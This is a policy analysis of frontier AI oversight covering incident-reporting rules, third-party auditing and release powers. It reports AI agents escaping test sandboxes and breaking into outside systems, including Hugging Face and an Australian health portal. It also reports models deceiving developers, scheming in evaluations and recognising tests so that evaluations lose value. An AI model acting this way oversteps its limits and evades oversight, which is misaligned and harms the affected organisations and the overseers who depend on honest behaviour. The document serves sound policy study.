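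Deciding what counts as "material" will be difficult. Courts and accountants have spent decades defining the word for company finances, but nobody has done this for automated research. ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which could set a numerical threshold, such as a rise of five percentage points in the share of autonomous compute. Developers may also fear that the filings would reveal their research strategy. ARI would exempt the filings from freedom-of-information requests and limit published summaries to safety, evaluation and oversight. That should satisfy a company worried about its competitors. Spies are a harder problem, because a government file on how every leading developer automates its research would be an obvious target.

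Like ARI, the expert panel that advised Governor Newsom in November recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### Incidents and deadlines

Quarterly filings are too slow for emergencies, so the laws require separate reports of serious incidents. Before these laws, governments relied on developers to report voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents, though leading developers had agreed to share threats and vulnerabilities with one another. The rules and proposals now differ in how long a developer has to report and in what starts the reporting period.

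| Rule or proposal | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
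| Newsom's panel, for California | Not yet drafted | 48 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| Australia's plan | Not yet settled | "Rapidly" |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A developer's engineers might suspect that one of its models has broken into another company's systems, and its lawyers might take three more weeks to conclude that the event meets the legal definition. New York's 72-hour deadline could run from the engineers' suspicion, but in California the developer could argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only when the lawyers finished.

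A developer faces a reporting deadline only if an event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only other reportable incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

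### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agent gained access. The government called the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman.

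| Counting from | Days until notice | Against 72 hours | Against 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on 18 June | 84 | 81 days late | 69 days late |
| Awareness, if on 1 August | 40 | 37 days late | 25 days late |
| Awareness, if on 31 August | 10 | 7 days late | 5 days early |

Neither state starts the clock at the moment of access, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. Counting from awareness, OpenAI would have missed New York's limit whichever day in August it found out. It would have met California's only if it found out on 26 August or later. (New York's law was not yet in force, and neither state's law requires notice to a foreign government. The comparison only shows how the two limits would work.)

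At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. No reporting deadline would have shortened that period, but a duty to monitor the models might have. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal is a good one, even though OpenAI, whose own monitoring had just failed, had an obvious interest in putting its rivals under the same duty.

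The definitions are a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or losses anywhere near a billion dollars, so SB 53 would almost certainly not have covered the access to the portal unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The same is probably true of New York's amended law. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was more likely to cover it. According to the National Law Review, that version's list of safety incidents included critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The original bill text from the New York State Senate shows that the list also included certain autonomous behaviour by a model, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawyers could at least have argued that access to health statistics was such evidence.

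The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in terms of harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, a definition that fits a statistics portal poorly. The Code of Practice fits better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but it is unclear how far this requirement applies outside Europe.

Australia responded with a Rapid Review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which made 18 recommendations. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Such a duty would have covered the portal, because it depends on what the model did, not on whether anyone was hurt. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, and its plan for frontier developers includes a duty to notify it of incidents. It has not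 yet defined an incident or specified how many hours "rapidly" means, and both will be subject to consultation with the companies.

### Who knew about Hugging Face

The other well-known case of the summer became public much faster, mainly because the victim noticed. Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, detected an intrusion in July, stopped it without help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face shut it down, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

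KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, because nobody was killed or injured and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound, but the second is more doubtful, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer might argue that bypassing the company's controls was the sort of unplanned behaviour the law was meant to cover, but would also have to show that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. A company that decides for itself whether to report is also unlikely to choose the interpretation that requires it to.

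The rest came out through prosecutors. In a letter of 4 August, a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident and protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Even so, the public had heard of only a few such cases before the lawsuit, and no comparable figure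 exists for any other developer.

In September, Newsom asked for proposals to widen SB 53's definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and his panel recommended broader reporting two months later. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the current law for dealing with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That was a reasonable defence in 2025, but the events of 2026 showed that a model breaking into another organisation's computers is a demonstrated risk, and the law still doesn't clearly require anyone to report such a break-in.

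### Employees and formal requests

Employees can tell officials about things that required reports don't cover. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish risk staff for reporting that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

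These rights belong to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A server engineer who notices strange traffic may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53. The narrow definition of an incident also means that a company can keep quiet about some events without breaking a reporting rule. To be protected, a risk employee who discloses such an event has to rely on a reasonable belief that the danger was catastrophic.

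Newsom's panel would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. New York's amended law contains none, according to Morrison Foerster, though the version the legislature first passed prohibited retaliation. Connecticut's narrower law, by contrast, focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

Officials can also demand information. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce binding requests under Article 91 of the AI Act. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. It can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Developer A, with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can request information before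 any incident occurs, but it has to know what to ask for. A request for the results of biological tests, for example, would not have revealed the Australian portal incident, while a request for every known case of an agent reaching an outside system would have, but only after OpenAI had found it.

In American states, oversight mostly begins when someone suspects a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, such as regular audits, and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face case largely fit this criticism. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

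### The price of reporting

A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude from that lawsuit that disclosing an incident invites legal action. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The lack of disclosures from Google, Meta and xAI does not show that they had nothing to disclose.

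Bonta accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and misleading statements, not of reporting incidents, and the fines he seeks are small. At $2,500 per violation, they would total $200,000 for each defendant if a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation. Court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more. But the complaint uses a number that OpenAI supplied, and a company could avoid supplying such a number by not counting its escapes.

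Australia has considered limited-use protection, which restricts when a regulator can use information a company volunteered in enforcement action against it. The aim is to encourage firms to report early and openly. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding these protections. The Rapid Review recommended exploring something similar for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to the criminal law to address serious misconduct. The government accepted both ideas, but its announced plan for frontier developers doesn't mention the protections. ARI would include a similar protection in its quarterly filings, where a developer would face a penalty for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

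SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not stop the Attorney General from relying on them in court. Barring that use could let a reckless company make evidence of its own misconduct harder to use by rushing to report it. That risk seems worth taking for near misses, which officials may never hear about otherwise, but much less so for incidents in which people were hurt, since those are hard to hide anyway.

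Kolt and colleagues suggest pairing the protection with a reward. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive what the others had contributed, and commercially sensitive details would go only to the government. For example, if one company reported that an agent had escaped its test environment, the other contributors would learn of it in time to check their own.

### Who reads the reports

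SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of critical incidents. The office only has to receive the quarterly summaries about internal use and keep them secure, so officials could legally file them away for years without reviewing them. Kolt and colleagues thought that whoever receives such information needs tight security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act. An emergency agency may have tight security but lack technical competence.

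On 10 November, Carnegie published a review by Ziosi and 12 co-authors of how California is carrying out SB 53. They found that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, and the reviewers expect more such incidents. Their main recommendations are that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices that will shape the state's approach for years, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should triage information about incidents.

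Triage will become more important if the definition widens. If eight developers each had as many losses of control to report as OpenAI, the office would receive about 640 reports. Most would probably describe an agent that reached somewhere it shouldn't have and did little there. Officials would need to recognise the few that looked like the start of another Hugging Face incident, and those who had read the internal-use summaries would have a better chance of doing so.

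Few people have the knowledge for this work, as the later careers of contributors to Carnegie's review show. People who helped to think through the reporting system now work on both sides of it. Since finishing their part of the review, one co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the review, and California has gained an official who knows the subject.

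The public will see very little of what the office receives. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to keep the report vague to avoid identifying any of them. Unless developers have volunteered more than SB 53 requires, the first report may contain almost nothing about the events of 2026.

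## Checking what developers claim

Developers write nearly all the documents that officials receive, so someone else has to check separately whether those documents are true and whether they are good enough. A compliance check tests whether a developer does what it promised in its own safety framework, while an adequacy check tests whether the framework is good enough by a standard the developer did not set.

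Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on 20 simulated company networks, and to add safeguards if the model breaks into at least 10. The newest model breaks into 8. An examiner finds that staff ran the test properly, recorded the result honestly and released the model without extra safeguards, as the framework allows, so the developer passes the compliance check. But a criminal gang could point the same model at thousands of real companies. A security expert might well think that 2 break-ins should have triggered the safeguards, and on that view the developer fails the adequacy check.

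Suppose a stricter rival promises to act at 2 break-ins but does so a week late. It fails its compliance check, though its model is probably the safer of the two. A law that requires only compliance checks therefore rewards developers for promising less.

ARI would require both compliance checks and adequacy checks. It would let private firms help with compliance checks, since these compare a company's conduct with a fixed, published text. It would never delegate adequacy checks, because their results influence what the next rules should require. ARI also wants examiners to test models and inspect companies. Testing can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test.

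AEI argues that oversight should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An adequacy standard that fixed the 20 networks in law would be out of date within a year or two. But this is mainly a reason to keep such details out of statute. An examiner could still judge each year's threshold against that year's attacks.

### Who does the checking

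Two government bodies, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute, have done much of the outside testing so far. Developers give them access to a model, often before release, and the testers try to get dangerous help from it or defeat its safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025) that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute prototypes of safeguards and versions of models that don't refuse requests, neither of which ordinary customers can get.

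That sort of access matters because a test score depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 3% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. An evaluator with access to the model can follow 10 failed attempts with another 90.

Both bodies mostly depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, which is a weakness. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report might worry about getting the next model late, or not at all. Evaluators also have access for only a short part of a model's lifetime, and may never see a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

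Bank supervisors solve the second problem with standing teams, which the US Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. ARI would create a similar team to examine developers' safety practices. Such examiners learn how a company works and notice when something changes, but they also need to make the company fix the problems they find. Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but had not forced the bank to fix them before it failed in March 2023. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

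In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed something similar, with outside evaluators embedded in each company. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). By November Amodei wanted companies to be required to embed evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and watch how the company uses it internally, which periodic visitors cannot do. They would also work closely with the people they are checking, so their independence would depend heavily on who employs them, who can remove them, and whether they can take a concern to the government without the company's permission. If only a voluntary pledge sets these terms, the company can change them from year to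 year.

Private auditors are the other possibility. Accounting firms already audit companies' finances, and a few specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models. Private auditors can hire quickly and pay well, and a government short of experts may need them. Normally the company picks and pays its auditor, and there is unusually good evidence on how that affects the results.

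### When the firm picks and pays its auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

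Under the new rules, a factory no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system missed most violations. Auditors working under it reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditor's work under both sets of rules, so the false reports were due more to the old incentives than to bad auditors.

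Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. But the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the pollution limits had not changed.

The same incentive clearly exists in AI. An auditor who embarrasses a developer can lose one of very few possible clients, and nothing about AI makes that pressure easier to resist. Assigning auditors and pooling their fees would also be easy to copy in AI.

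Repeat measurements are harder for AI models than for factory chimneys. A technician in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and get the true pollution figure, but no instrument measures the chance that a model escapes control. Many of a developer's other claims can be checked, such as whether staff ran a test before release, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the published score matches the logs. A regulator could already re-check a random sample of those. It could also look for results that fall just under a threshold more often than chance would suggest, though with only a handful of developers it would take a while to see a pattern.

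The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. Its results may also depend on the reports going to a regulator with power to punish, which gave factories a reason to care what the auditors wrote.

### What happened when Boeing checked itself

Aviation went further than paying for private auditors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, lets some employees of manufacturers act on its behalf. Boeing paid the "authorized representatives" who reviewed its work for the FAA. This arrangement made sense because the FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers knew the aircraft best. Flying became very safe under this system.

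Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

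The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA was supposed to make that judgment itself, but it had delegated so much of the compliance work that it no longer could.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system, activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the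 agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

Like the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, an evaluator embedded at an AI developer would depend on the company for information and work among people with a release date to meet. Unlike them, she would not depend on the company for her pay or her job, provided an outsider controlled both. Government evaluators working outside the company could still find that a model had changed since they assessed it. Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software after FAA engineers had formed their view of it, and a developer can change a model far more easily than Boeing can change an aircraft.

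After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let manufacturers' employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but a December 2020 law gave the agency more say over who acts for it and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The same approach seems right for AI. Regulators can use a company's knowledge, and even its staff, as long as they keep enough people of their own who could do the work themselves.

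### ARI's three phases

ARI's blueprint tries to apply these lessons from the start. It assumes that no healthy market for outside verification exists today and that one may never appear.

In the first phase, the government does all the checking. In the second, each developer faces two examinations in each risk domain, one by the government and one by an accredited private verifier that the developer selects. In the third, private verifiers do both examinations, with one verifier selected by the developer and the other assigned by the government. A domain moves to the next phase only when a designated official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers exist for it. Checks on cyberattacks could therefore reach the third phase while checks on loss of control are still in the first.

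Only compliance work ever moves from the government to the verifiers. The government keeps every adequacy check and still does a share of the compliance examinations in every domain and phase, so that its staff stay in practice and can compare their own results with the verifiers'. As the number of developers and models grows, ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of competence.

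Suppose that in the third phase the verifier chosen by the developer reports 4 break-ins out of 20, and the one assigned by the government reports 11. The gap would trigger a review and possibly a special examination, and a verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. But if both verifiers were lenient, there would be no gap. The firm assigned by the government may be lenient because it hopes the developer will select it next year. The examinations that the government conducts itself protect against this, so reducing their share to save money would be a mistake.

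Fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, as in Gujarat. ARI would also rotate examiners, restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they check, and cap the share of revenue a verifier can earn from one developer. The cap will be awkward because, at 20%, a verifier with no other business would need at least five developers as clients, and California's law covers only about five to eight companies. ARI says the cap should suit the size of the market, so it would probably be loose at first. Verifiers that also audit banks or hospitals would meet it more easily, though they may know less about frontier models.

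ARI's model for supervising the verifiers is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The PCAOB's record suggests that auditors need close inspection. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that 46% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. But these deficiencies occurred in a mature profession with decades of standards, which AI auditing does not yet have.

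Liability is the other safeguard. To help the market start, ARI would consider giving verifiers limited protection from lawsuits while the government examines the same domain, and would reduce that protection once people rely on the verifiers' work. Developers would never gain immunity by passing a check.

### What the laws require so far

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

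The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prohibit crude bribes, but they don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material.

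The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Because this is a compliance check, the auditor has no standard for objecting if the framework sets its threshold at 10 break-ins. One possible exception is that the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could read that as a reason to test whether the developer's safety claims are true, although auditors hoping for repeat business probably won't do so.

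Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those offices can ask for access to the report, but it is still subject to redactions. Yet another clause protects unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests, which suggests legislators expected them to receive some. Illinois would get more from its audits if it required developers to hand over the full text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them.

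California has passed two laws about auditors, but no state law requires a frontier developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and anyone who had a major role in the subject of an audit as the company's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it.

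Legislators also softened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit, which earlier versions banned for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply to the developer immediately afterwards. The longer ban was worth keeping, because developers pay very well and employ many of the people who understand the subject.

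The second law, SB 813, creates a scheme for "independent verification organizations", which no developer has to use. The state must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help decide what makes a good verifier.

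The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That would have been a bad bargain, because firms would have paid for certificates that protected them in court. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The California State Assembly's *SB 813* describes another draft, which included a state commission and an "advanced safety standard" against which verifiers could assess models. The final law has neither, though they were the closest the bill came to an adequacy check. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, still says it establishes independent evaluations, but it sets out who may call themselves a designated evaluator rather than requiring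 evaluations. That is useful preparation if California later makes them compulsory.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has the earliest deadlines and the least force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The external auditor's task is to assess whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls and monitoring are intended to do, so this is also a compliance check.

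On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment, including unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

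CNA (2026) took these dates from a White House statement. The order is strange because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor will check it against. If auditors help write those standards in January, they will later audit their own work, which AB 1405 will forbid in California from 2029.

Experts disagree about how far to trust the companies under the accord. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. The report also notes that companies were already taking some of the promised measures. Involving the board is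 still an improvement at companies that hadn't already done so, because directors can overrule a manager who wants to ignore an auditor. It is much less clear what the public and the government will learn from these audits, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

Compared with what worked in Gujarat, the new arrangements look weak:

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker compares the firm with | Does the government repeat some checks? |
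|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Legal pollution limit | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | Central pool | Legal pollution limit | Researchers did |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Its own framework and the law's duties | Not required |
| California, SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay | Methods the verifier proposes | Not required |
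| White House Accord | Company | Company | Its own controls | Not mentioned |
| ARI, third phase | Developer chooses one, government the other | Developers, through a government-run fund | Framework for compliance, federal standard for adequacy | Yes |

Illinois could close much of the gap by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself, without changing the rest of its law. There may be too few qualified auditors to assign, but that is a reason to start by assigning half of the auditors, as ARI would, rather than to let every developer choose its own.

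### What even an honest checker can miss

Even an independent examiner faces a technical problem that pollution inspectors don't, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), an expert review backed by some 30 governments, reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) says that Apollo Research saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its early tests of the model. But the model showed so many signs of recognising the tests that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

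When models can tell that they are being tested, tests of behaviour are undermined more than tests of ability. A model that hacks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whereas good behaviour from a model that thinks it is being watched is much weaker evidence. If an examiner runs 1,000 realistic tasks and sees no misconduct, a standard statistical rule lets her be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. For a model that performs a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 3,000 cases of misconduct daily. The calculation also only works if the model treats the tests like real tasks, and the examiner doesn't know whether it does.

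Access to a model's internals helps a little in checking whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests, and misbehaviour rose moderately in some cases. Few outsiders could have run that experiment, which is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators. Evaluators can also study what models did in real use, where there was no test to recognise.

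METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the Hugging Face attack reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No small team can read that much closely, so METR used AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and that METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator shouldn't need free credits from the company it is investigating, and a model might share blind spots with others in its family. A public fund for computing costs would deal with the first problem, and checking the material again with a rival developer's model would reduce the second.

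Test results also go out of date, because a developer can change a model, its filters or its monitoring systems overnight. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reported this and stated that later training had largely fixed the problem. That was a good outcome, but Apollo's finding concerned a version that was never released to the public, and readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic for information about the released version.

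Safeguards can improve quickly too. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. They broke the safeguards of every system they tested. A certificate that safeguards "work" is therefore close to meaningless without a date, a version number and an estimate of the effort needed to break them.

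An annual audit is poorly suited to systems that change this often. A developer that releases a model every three months and adjusts its filters every week will go through four models and about 50 sets of filters between one Illinois audit and the next. Auditors could ask for a log of every change to the safeguards and rerun a fixed set of tests after the important ones. Standing examiners could do this continuously. Either approach would have a better chance of catching a change like the one to MCAS, whose final design differed from the approved one.

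The last gap is that nobody has agreed on auditing standards for frontier safety, even though Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". California's AB 1405 allows for this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The lack of standards will make early audits less reliable, but if governments wait for a mature auditing profession before requiring audits, one may never develop.

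Experts could agree fairly quickly that a developer should set its threshold before seeing the score, record how many attempts it allowed, and keep the logs, but they may argue for years about how much risk of losing control of a model is tolerable. Until they settle the remaining standards, the most useful part of an audit may be the auditor's description of what it did not assess and of any material gaps in its evidence or access, which AB 1405 makes compulsory.

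## Deciding whether a model may be released or must be withdrawn

If an auditor finds a serious danger in a model, someone needs the power to keep that model from the public. None of the three state frontier laws directly gives officials that power, so the developer normally decides. The US federal government has no law written for this purpose either, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

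### What a power to intervene has to settle

Someone must have the power to decide whether a model may be released or must be withdrawn, but every candidate has a weakness. An intelligence agency such as the NSA understands cyberattacks but seldom explains its decisions in public. A cabinet secretary can act within hours but could do so out of spite. A judge is more independent but relies on lawyers to explain the evidence and usually needs time to consider it.

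Whoever decides also needs a standard of proof, because tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a tester estimates a 1 in 10 chance that a new model would let criminals do $20 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. If a month's delay would cost $300 million and give the developer enough time to fix the problem, waiting is worthwhile. But a law that lets officials act only when harm is more likely than not would allow the release. If the law instead let them act on any flaw in a model's safeguards, they could stop almost any release they liked, because testers can find some flaw in almost every model.

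A review without a deadline can turn into a ban that nobody has to justify. If there is a deadline, the law has to specify what happens when the government misses it. If the developer may then release the model, an overworked agency will approve models by default, and a developer may be tempted to answer the agency's questions slowly. If the model stays blocked, the agency can avoid a decision by waiting.

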